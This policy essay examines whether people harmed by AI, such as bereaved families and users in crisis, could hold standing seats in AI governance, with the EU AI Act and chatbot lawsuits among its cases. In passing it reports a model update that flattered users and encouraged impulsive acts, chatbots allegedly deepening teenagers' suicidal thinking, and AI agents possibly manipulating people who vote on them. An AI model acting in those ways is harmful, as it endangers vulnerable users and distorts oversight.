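Meta's Oversight Board has more authority than OpenAI's council. Meta set it up in 2020 and funds it through a trust. The members, who include lawyers, academics and journalists, can overturn Meta's decisions to keep or remove individual posts. Unlike the Dutch Parents' Committee, the board also has a deadline for replies to its policy recommendations, which Meta has promised to answer within 60 days.

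Meta's Oversight Board has ruled on sexual deepfakes. In one 2024 case, Meta left an AI-generated nude image of an Indian public figure on Instagram after a user reported it, and removed it only after the board chose to hear the appeal. An appeal like this can help someone whose image is already circulating. However, the board judges posts, so it cannot require a developer to stop its model from making such images, and it reserves no seats for people who have appeared in them.

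The other companies have given outsiders either less security or a different job:

- **Google** announced an external council on AI ethics in 2019 and dissolved it about a week later, after employees objected to one of its members.
- **Anthropic** has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company and can elect most of its board. They could in principle choose a director who had been harmed by AI, but they are there to protect the company's public mission and do not represent an affected group.
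- **Character.AI**, which runs an app for talking to invented characters, has worked with online safety organisations but does not appear to have a standing body of users or parents.

Companies also work with charities that know victims well. OpenAI developed a tool with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children to detect child sexual abuse images, including AI-generated ones. In early tests, it flagged 48% fewer images while catching the same number of abusive ones, according to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026). That would leave human reviewers fewer images to check. The charity can speak for children who could hardly sit on a committee, but helping to build a detector does not give it a say over what image generators can produce.

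### Why a sample of the public is not a seat

In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for an AI model. The participants roughly matched the adult population in age, sex, income and region. They could submit statements about how the model should behave, and they voted on one another's. The organisers kept statements that won support across groups with different opinions, and reworded them as principles for training.

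Anthropic then trained one small model on the public's principles and another on its own. The two sets of principles overlapped by about half, but the public's put more weight on objectivity and on making the model accessible to people with disabilities. The models were about equally capable, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a standard test. Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights from this exercise to the training of Claude 3, a commercial product.

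A representative sample contains very few people who have suffered a rare harm. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. A random sample of 1,000 users would include one or two of them. Even if one of them proposed a good rule, hundreds of people who had never needed it would have to support it.

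The participants' role also ended once they had voted, so they could not check how Anthropic had reworded their statements or object if a later model did not follow them. In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world about its rules for model behaviour, and in 2023, Meta held discussions about chatbots with about 1,500 people from four countries. Neither exercise created a body that could take up the subject again on its own initiative.

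For some questions, a sample of the public is a better choice than a panel of people harmed by AI. A chatbot's tone on political subjects, for example, affects nearly everyone who uses it, and bereaved parents would have no special claim to set it. But in deciding how a chatbot should respond to a suicidal teenager, the experience of a few families may be more useful than the votes of a thousand people.

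### What Hollywood writers won

The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, struck for nearly five months in 2023, partly over AI. Its agreement with the studios bars a company from requiring a writer to use software such as ChatGPT. A company must also tell writers when material it gives them came from generative AI (models that produce text, images or video).

The agreement also requires each company to meet with the guild at least twice a year, if the guild asks, to discuss the company's current and planned use of generative AI in film development and production. The talks can be confidential. This is only a right to be informed and heard, but writers can use it to ask about a new tool before it has replaced anyone.

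In 2026 the guild kept all of its earlier protections, according to the WGA's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*. The law firm Jackson Lewis says the new agreement focuses on transparency about training data. The agreement keeps the meetings and requires companies to give the guild written notice, which should help the guild know what to ask. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* still found the guild's summary of the deal "fairly light" on AI.

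More than 90% of voting members approved the contract, by 4,282 votes to 456 (WGA, 2026). The deal also rescued the guild's health fund, so members may have voted for it without being satisfied with the AI terms. The contract runs for four years, until May 2030. AI may change a great deal in that time, and the meetings will be the writers' main formal way to respond before the next negotiation.

Another problem is that the contract binds studios, which are mostly deployers. The guild can ask a studio how it uses a model but has no right to meet with the developer. In late 2024 the guild urged the studios, which own the copyright in most of its members' scripts, to take legal action against companies that had trained AI on those scripts. Henerson (2026) describes the guild's work on AI since the strike as a continuing fight.

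Performers have put pressure on a developer directly. In October 2025 the actor Bryan Cranston complained to his union, SAG-AFTRA, that people were using OpenAI's video generator, Sora, to copy his face and voice. OpenAI tightened its safeguards and expressed regret in a joint statement with Cranston, the union and talent agencies. A schoolgirl depicted in a sexual deepfake, without fame or a union, could not count on such a quick response.

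Most novelists and illustrators have no collective agreement. Some have sued, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, to settle a case over pirated books. The settlement compensated authors for past copying but gave them no vote on what future models are trained on.

### What bereaved families obtained

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that he had withdrawn from his family while in a deep relationship with the app's chatbots, and that the company had not responded adequately when he expressed suicidal thoughts. Other families later filed lawsuits too.

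In autumn 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Few advisory bodies have been associated with a change this large. The lawsuits were surely one reason for the change, but regulators and lawmakers were also pressuring the company.

In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google settled with Garcia and four other families, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The terms were not available. The company and the families' law firm said they would keep working together on youth safety, but their statement did not describe a committee or any rights for the parents. The settlement also meant no jury would decide whether the company was responsible for the deaths.

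Testimony had a wider effect than the settlements. It helped parents who had no seat at any company create a legal duty that many companies must obey. Garcia and Matthew Raine, Adam's father, testified before a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025. The following month California passed a law on companion chatbots, which Garcia had supported. The law requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and lets people injured by violations sue.

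Public attention also seems to have revived an idea from OpenAI's research. Based on a March 2025 study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, safety researchers suggested that ChatGPT nudge people in very long sessions to take a break. Some colleagues thought the study was too small, and the suggestion stalled until reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected, according to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. OpenAI launched parental controls in September 2025, about a month after the Raines sued.

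The lawsuits may have influenced the decision on adult mode more than the expert council did, though no one has shown a direct link. In March 2026, the week it shelved the feature, OpenAI told investors that the suits over users' deaths were among the top risks to its business. Investors were already worried about its reputation, and another product that could deepen users' attachment to a chatbot would have added to the risk.

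Eight state attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs filed complaints against OpenAI on 13 and 14 October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. A California court is handling many of the private cases together.

Charbel Habib, whose family lives in Lebanon, is one of the plaintiffs. His 15-year-old son, Mathias, died after conversations with ChatGPT that Habib believes convinced the boy he was bound to suffer, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*. Habib can sue in California even though he can't vote there. Like the other families, he could sue only after a death, and he needed lawyers willing to take the case. Even if he wins damages, OpenAI will largely decide how to redesign ChatGPT unless a court orders specific changes.

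### The EU AI Act's Advisory Forum

The EU's AI Act gives civil society a formal place on an Advisory Forum. The forum advises the European Commission, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and the AI Board, which brings together the member states. It first met on 19 June 2026, according to the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2026). The agency is one of five permanent members, along with the EU's cybersecurity agency and three standards organisations.

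The Commission chose another 174 members from more than 700 applicants, for two-year terms. Only 36 represent organisations registered as non-profit, according to ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026). ECNL, a civil society group that has a seat, says this falls short of the balance the Act requires. The Act reserves no places for people harmed by AI, so a bereaved parent or a rejected benefit claimant would have to rely on one of these organisations to speak for them.

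The forum must meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report, which makes it harder to close quietly than a company's council. But it can only advise. The Act provides for it to write opinions when the Commission or the Board asks, whereas Amsterdam's claimants could offer advice without being asked. The Act does not require the Commission or the Board to follow the forum's opinions or to explain a refusal.

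The forum also started late. The Commission took nine months after applications closed to choose the members. In the meantime, the Commission worked on guidance about banned and high-risk systems, and the EU negotiated amendments to the Act. In July 2026 the forum still had no settled rules of procedure or co-chairs.

Experts have a more direct role in overseeing frontier AI. A separate Scientific Panel of 60 specialists focuses on general-purpose models and can formally alert the Commission to serious risks. In October 2026 it held a special meeting about incidents in which people had lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. That subject plainly requires technical knowledge, but such knowledge may not be enough to decide how a chatbot should treat a lonely teenager.

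### Duties to inform workers and assess effects on rights

The AI Act also gives some affected people rights against deployers. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. If the hypothetical delivery platform employed its riders and used a frontier model to assign orders according to their behaviour, it would probably have to inform the riders' council first, but this part of the Act would not require it to consider the council's response.

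Under the EU AI Act, public bodies and some private deployers, such as banks that score people's credit, must assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. They must identify the groups likely to be affected, the harm those groups might suffer and how people can complain. The Act's preamble encourages deployers to involve representatives of those groups, but the binding articles do not require it, so a welfare agency could complete its assessment without consulting any claimants.

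Both duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment, credit and welfare, and postponed the rules for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported. Neither duty would normally cover a teenager's private conversations with ChatGPT, because a general-purpose chatbot is not automatically a high-risk system. The Act does require developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, which the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026, but it does not require them to consult the people who would be harmed.

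## Could standing bodies of affected people work for frontier AI?

No frontier AI company appears to have given harmed users a permanent seat in its governance, so the evidence on whether a standing body would work comes mostly from other fields. That evidence suggests a standing body could help with a narrow subject, such as how a chatbot responds to people in crisis, if someone outside the company can act on the body's advice. It could do much less about what goes into a model's training or about catastrophes that have not happened.

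### What the earlier bodies could take for granted

Oakland's privacy commission had an easier job than a council of affected people at OpenAI would have. It knew whom the police cameras affected, a single city council made the decision, anyone could describe what a licence-plate reader does, and the city could reverse its decision by switching the cameras off. Most of the bodies that achieved something had the same four advantages.

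The people affected by a general-purpose chatbot are not a known group. More than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Those affected also include users' relatives who have never opened the app.

OpenAI is the single decision-maker for ChatGPT. It builds the model and runs the chatbot, so it could not blame a client for the rules, as content moderators' employers do. But other companies build products on the same models, and a council at OpenAI would have little say over those products.

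The system is hard to define because it keeps changing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of one model, GPT-4o, in about a year, each combining many smaller adjustments. A model that a council reviewed in March could behave differently by June.

Some decisions about AI models are very easy to reverse. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. Few public bodies can reverse a decision that fast. But a developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, and restoring an old version cannot undo a death that has already happened.

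Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, reach similar conditions with a mathematical model in which people spend a special currency to keep an AI agent running or to halt it. The agent gets computing power only while its supporters are far enough ahead. To stop rich people from buying the result, the model takes the square root of each contribution, adds these up for each side and squares the total. Five supporters who give 4 units each score (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)² = 100, while one objector who gives 36 units scores only 36, despite giving more than the supporters' combined 20.

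The formula protects a large group from being overpowered by wealthy people, but the people harmed by a chatbot are usually a minority. If a million supporters gave one unit each, a thousand objectors would have to give a million units each to match them. Chandra and colleagues intend the scheme only for a bounded community, reversible effects and verifiable outcomes. They also leave open how to stop an AI agent from manipulating the people who vote on it, which would be a serious problem with users who have grown attached to a chatbot.

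### Too many people, with too little in common

A dozen council members could not represent all the people who show explicit signs of suicidal planning in conversations with ChatGPT. There may be about 1.35 million of them a week, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), which applies OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% to 900 million users.

Affected people also want different things. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a British poll of people who had used chatbots for their mental health. Of those polled, 66% found chatbots beneficial, 20% said a chatbot had helped them avoid a possible crisis, and 11% reported receiving harmful information about suicide. Bereaved families might favour restrictions that would cut off people whom chatbots had helped.

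A council that only reports faults does not need to be typical of all users. On questions of value, a council can record disagreement without settling it. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose doing this in the written principles that developers use to train a model, with Denmark as their example. They would mark a principle as "contested" if the dispute over it persists after informed discussion, divides groups rather than just individuals, and concerns values rather than facts. The document would then include both the main version and the minority's, and the same people would draft both so that the minority's version was not worse written.

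In a computer simulation by Beltoft and colleagues, the principles stayed stable even when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as people with good intentions held three-quarters of the seats on the deciding body. The simulation doesn't show how to find those people. The researchers also leave it to whoever trains or deploys the model to choose how it behaves on a contested point, so a company would still make the final choice about its own model.

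### Choices made during training

A council that meets after a model's release cannot affect what data the developer used or whether it built the model. This objection is strong for writers who do not want their books in the training data, but weaker for people in crisis, because much of a chatbot's manner comes from later training that the company repeats with each major update.

In this later stage, the model writes answers, the company scores them using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April 2025 update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had limited flattery. A bereaved parent can have a view on how much a distressed person's approval should count without any technical training.

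Being present at the right time may not be enough. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said before the release that the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because the users who had tried it liked it. It later said this was "the wrong call" and promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block future releases.

*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests a more radical approach, in which different groups train small models using their own data and priorities, and developers combine these models into one system. The prototype used models from academic researchers. The approach could give writers or patients a role in training, but only if frontier companies built their models this way.

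### Secrecy and security

Companies have good reasons to keep some things from a council, including users' private conversations and details that would help people get around safeguards. Members reviewing crisis responses still need test results, notice of planned changes and examples of what went wrong, but they do not need the model's code.

OpenAI already uses AI systems to review millions of conversations, explain failures and describe the effect on the user, and it has published paraphrased examples. A council could receive similar summaries without reading anyone's messages. However, the AI reviewer could miss the same signs of harm as the chatbot, or nobody might tell it to look for them. In early 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations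 but not for psychological distress. An independent auditor could compare a sample of the summaries with the original conversations.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for tests of whether a model can help someone build a weapon. Publishing those tests could be dangerous, and members who could not see them would have nothing to judge, so vetted specialists should do that work.

### Catastrophes with no victims yet

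No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so there are no survivors to serve on a panel about preventing one. People at risk can sometimes organise in advance, as residents of Cordova, Alaska, did when they asked for a citizens' council two years before the Exxon Valdez spill. But those residents knew which terminal and which waters they were worried about. An AI catastrophe might threaten everyone. The affected group would then be the whole public, and elected governments are a more obvious way to represent it.

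Someone who has been through a chatbot-related delusion might recognise when a company is ignoring warnings, but would have no special knowledge of biological weapons. Chandra and colleagues exclude catastrophic and irreversible harm from their scheme and leave it to a fixed safety limit that no vote can raise. The objection seems right on this point.

### Could participation move closer to each use?

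In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) accept much of the argument about scale. They reviewed how developers gather public input on foundation models (general-purpose models that others adapt) and found a "participatory ceiling" on how much power people gain. Companies have little incentive to share control, and because the models are meant for every purpose, participants have to discuss abstractions. A teacher can say much more about a tutoring program in her own classroom than about whether an AI model should value respect above clarity.

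The proposal would add two layers above the foundation model. The "subfloor" consists of shared data, standards, audits and governance for one field, such as health care. The "surface" is a single application. In the medical example, patient groups pool recordings of accents and dialects that transcription software might handle badly, and use them to improve and audit a shared model. Each clinic then decides with its patients whether to use a transcription tool.

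The proposal restores two of the missing conditions, a known group and a definable system, but does much less to control the underlying foundation model. A subfloor can set rules for the applications built on it, but Suresh and colleagues ask the foundation model's developer only to remain "porous" to demands. If an update made the model worse at noticing distress, a patients' organisation could complain, or hospitals could agree not to buy the model until it passed the patients' tests. Binding the developer directly would require a contract or a law.

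Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that layers can make it unclear who is responsible for harm, and that participation takes time from people who may have little to spare. *Participatory AI* (2025) criticises the idea as an organisational workaround that stops short of a full design process. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) examines llama.cpp, software that lets people run AI models on their own machines, as a possible subfloor. The software lets more people take part, but they still depend on the companies that supply the models, and the chipmaker Nvidia shapes supposedly neutral parts of the software to favour its own products.

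The proposal also has a gap for ChatGPT users, because someone who talks to a chatbot at home has no institution, such as a hospital or newsroom, between them and the developer.

### Three places to put a body

| Location | What members could see | What they could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer of one application | Its settings, complaints and incidents, but little about the model's training | That application, if the deployer or a contract gives them the power |
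| Model developer | Planned updates, test results and incidents across the company's products | An update or feature, if the company or a law gives them the power |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets the regulator demand, from several companies | Nothing directly, but the regulator could act on their advice against any company the law covers |

A standing body would be easiest to start at an organization that deploys AI. A hospital's patients, for example, could examine its chatbot and persuade the hospital to drop it. They would have to examine it again whenever the developer changed the model, so the hospital's contract should require a new review after major updates. Mushkani proposes similar "re-commissioning" clauses for AI systems that cities buy.

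The developer has the best information and can fix a fault for every user at once, but it can also close a voluntary council. A regulator is harder for the company to dismiss, but it may learn of problems late and can enforce only existing law. As Peart and colleagues point out, California's and New York's rules on companion chatbots cover expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm but miss distress that emerges indirectly. For a chatbot used at home, the best arrangement is probably a council that works with the developer but that a regulator appoints, funds and backs.

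### A council of harmed users and bereaved families

Suppose a law required OpenAI to pay for a council on how ChatGPT responds to people in crisis. Its twelve members could be five former users harmed by a chatbot, five relatives, and two people who say a chatbot helped them through a crisis.

Users and the people close to them report different things. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 reports of harm to mental health, about half from users and half from relatives and friends. Relatives and friends mentioned isolation more often than users did, by 54 percentage points. This may be partly because people with delusions often don't recognise what is happening to them, though relatives may also report the more severe cases.

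The Human Line Project, the support group that collected these reports, had about 200 members in January 2026 (Michigan Public, 2026). The regulator could draw the body's members by lot from volunteers put forward by several such groups, so that neither the company nor any single group chose them. The regulator would need to recruit widely, since 69% of the reports came from North America.

Lawsuits complicate the choice of members. A man who helped found the support group is among eight plaintiffs suing OpenAI, according to Futurism's *Reality Check*. The company would reasonably object to showing him unpublished data. Plaintiffs could nominate members but wait to serve until their own cases end. Some other affected people have no such conflict. Laura Reiley, whose daughter died by suicide in 2025, had nearly 1,800 pages of her daughter's conversations with ChatGPT and chose to campaign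 for change without suing, NPR reports.

Paying twelve members $500 a day for three days a month would cost $216,000 a year. The money should go through the regulator, and the amount should not depend on what members advise. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) cites research in which payment reduced blood donation, but also warns against exploiting free labour. Letting members decline the fee would largely address both concerns. Members would also need a clinician and a data analyst on staff, the right to skip distressing material, and counselling that continues after their terms end.

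Each month OpenAI would give the council counts of known failures, summaries of examples and the results of standard tests. OpenAI's small review team cannot keep up with the conversations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, so the council should not rely on staff to find the failures and should collect outside reports too. It could use the method of Morrin and colleagues, in which the support group removed identifying details and pairs of clinicians classified each account. Such reports can give early warning, but they can't show how common a harm is or whether the chatbot caused it.

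For each update, the procedure could be:

1. OpenAI gives 15 working days' notice of any update that changes how the model talks to users, with its test results.
2. The council has the first ten of those days to send advice.
3. OpenAI has the remaining five to reply in writing, with reasons for anything it rejects. The council publishes both documents, leaving out details that would help people evade safeguards.
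4. If the council objects to the reply, it can refer the update to the regulator, which has ten more working days to approve it, attach conditions or block it.
5. In an emergency, OpenAI can release a fix immediately and explain it within two weeks.

OpenAI would have to consult the council before releasing a major update and reply to its response. If OpenAI refused to give notice or released the update early, the regulator could fine it and order it to restore the previous version. The council would have no veto, because twelve people have no mandate from 900 million users and might block a change that helped many of them. At five major updates a year, the three-week reviews would take 15 weeks, though some of that could overlap with the company's own testing.

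### What the council might discuss

Peart and colleagues provide a good test case. They worked with three community mental health support workers to write nine scenarios involving depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In each, a user asks for everyday help, such as what to cook with pasta and an egg, and mentions five signs of distress in passing. None was meant to amount to a crisis on its own. The researchers put all five in a single message or spread them over 21 turns of conversation.

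The support workers decided how a chatbot should respond, from suggesting support to pausing the task. GPT-5.5 and three other models met the workers' standard in 26–59% of conversations when the signs came together, but in only 3–6% when they were spread out. Claude Opus 5 did best, but still fell short in 13% of the conversations where the signs were spread out.

The council could ask OpenAI to make ChatGPT respond to such signs, but it would have to consider false alarms. If the chatbot wrongly treated 1% of its weekly users as distressed, that would be about nine million people, compared with the 1.35 million who may show explicit signs of suicidal planning. Seeing an unnecessary helpline number is far less intrusive than a fraud investigation, but people who see it too often may ignore it or hide how they feel. Former users could say which responses would have made them close the app.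 If members disagreed about when to interrupt, they could record both positions and ask OpenAI to explain its choice.

### Where it would probably fail

The council could easily miss the most important updates. OpenAI expected the April 2025 change to be fairly subtle, did not announce it in advance and had no specific test for flattery before release. A duty to report only changes to "crisis features" would not have covered it, so the procedure above covers every update to how the model talks. But this could give twelve part-time members more technical documents than they can read.

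They would also struggle to tell which change had caused a problem. In Morrin and colleagues' reports, harm most often began between April and September 2025, after the flattery update and a new memory feature. The researchers point out that growing chatbot use might explain the pattern just as well.

The company could also meet every deadline and change very little. If the law covered only explicit suicidal thoughts, the regulator might have no grounds to block an update that ignored subtler signs. Users who disliked the new safeguards could also switch to another chatbot, such as DeepSeek V4 or Llama 4 Maverick, which are both free online and were among the four models that did badly in Peart and colleagues' test. One council covering several companies would reduce this problem, but it would have even more to read.

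### Dividing the work with technical evaluators

Affected people can help decide what counts as a failure, and evaluators can measure how often it happens. Peart and colleagues divided the work similarly, with support workers setting the standard and researchers testing it in more than 7,400 conversations. But the support workers were professionals, so the study doesn't show what harmed users would add.

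NAMI, a large American mental health organisation, is trying something closer to the proposed council. People with experience of mental illness and their families help to write scenarios, decide what counts as a safe and supportive answer, and review chatbots' responses alongside clinicians. This could show whether these participants catch failures that clinicians miss.

Clinicians working by themselves have already found the main weakness in how chatbots respond to suicide risk. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the company Mpathic had 50 clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide. Its tests found that leading chatbots mostly avoid dangerous answers but struggle with subtle or gradual risk. But experts don't always agree on what makes a good answer. Peart and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies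 and often disagreed, because they gave different priority to safety, engagement and cultural context. Affected people have a stronger claim to be heard on how to weigh those priorities than on how to run the tests.

A council could also question a company's figures. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. It does not give the starting rate, so the improvement could be from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI tested for acute danger, while Peart and colleagues looked at milder signs, so both results can be right. A council could ask for the starting rate, and evaluators could rerun the tests with each new version.

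### Would the council make the company look safer than it is?

OpenAI could cite a council of bereaved families to a judge or a Senate committee while rejecting most of its advice. Companies often get credit for promises before anyone can check them. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) examined OpenAI's response to the death of a 16-year-old and classed its longer-term changes as "announced only". Suresh and colleagues warn that powerful organisations can use participation to contain opposition. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* adds that even an enforceable right to take part can become one more item to audit.

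Chandra and colleagues doubt that a company would voluntarily accept outside control, so they suggest capping its legal liability if it follows the process. This looks like a bad deal for bereaved families, because lawsuits seem to have changed chatbots more than advisory councils have, and because council members would be helping to limit the claims of families they had never met. A law requiring companies to have a council would remove the need to offer them a cap.

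Rules could make the council harder to exploit by requiring the company to publish a yearly list of the advice it rejected and legally barring it from using members' names in marketing. Members could also resign together and say why, which would embarrass the company, though they could do it only once. If a company offers seats without a regulator's backing, families could reasonably refuse. They can already collect reports and test chatbots from outside, as the Human Line Project and NAMI do, without lending the company their names.
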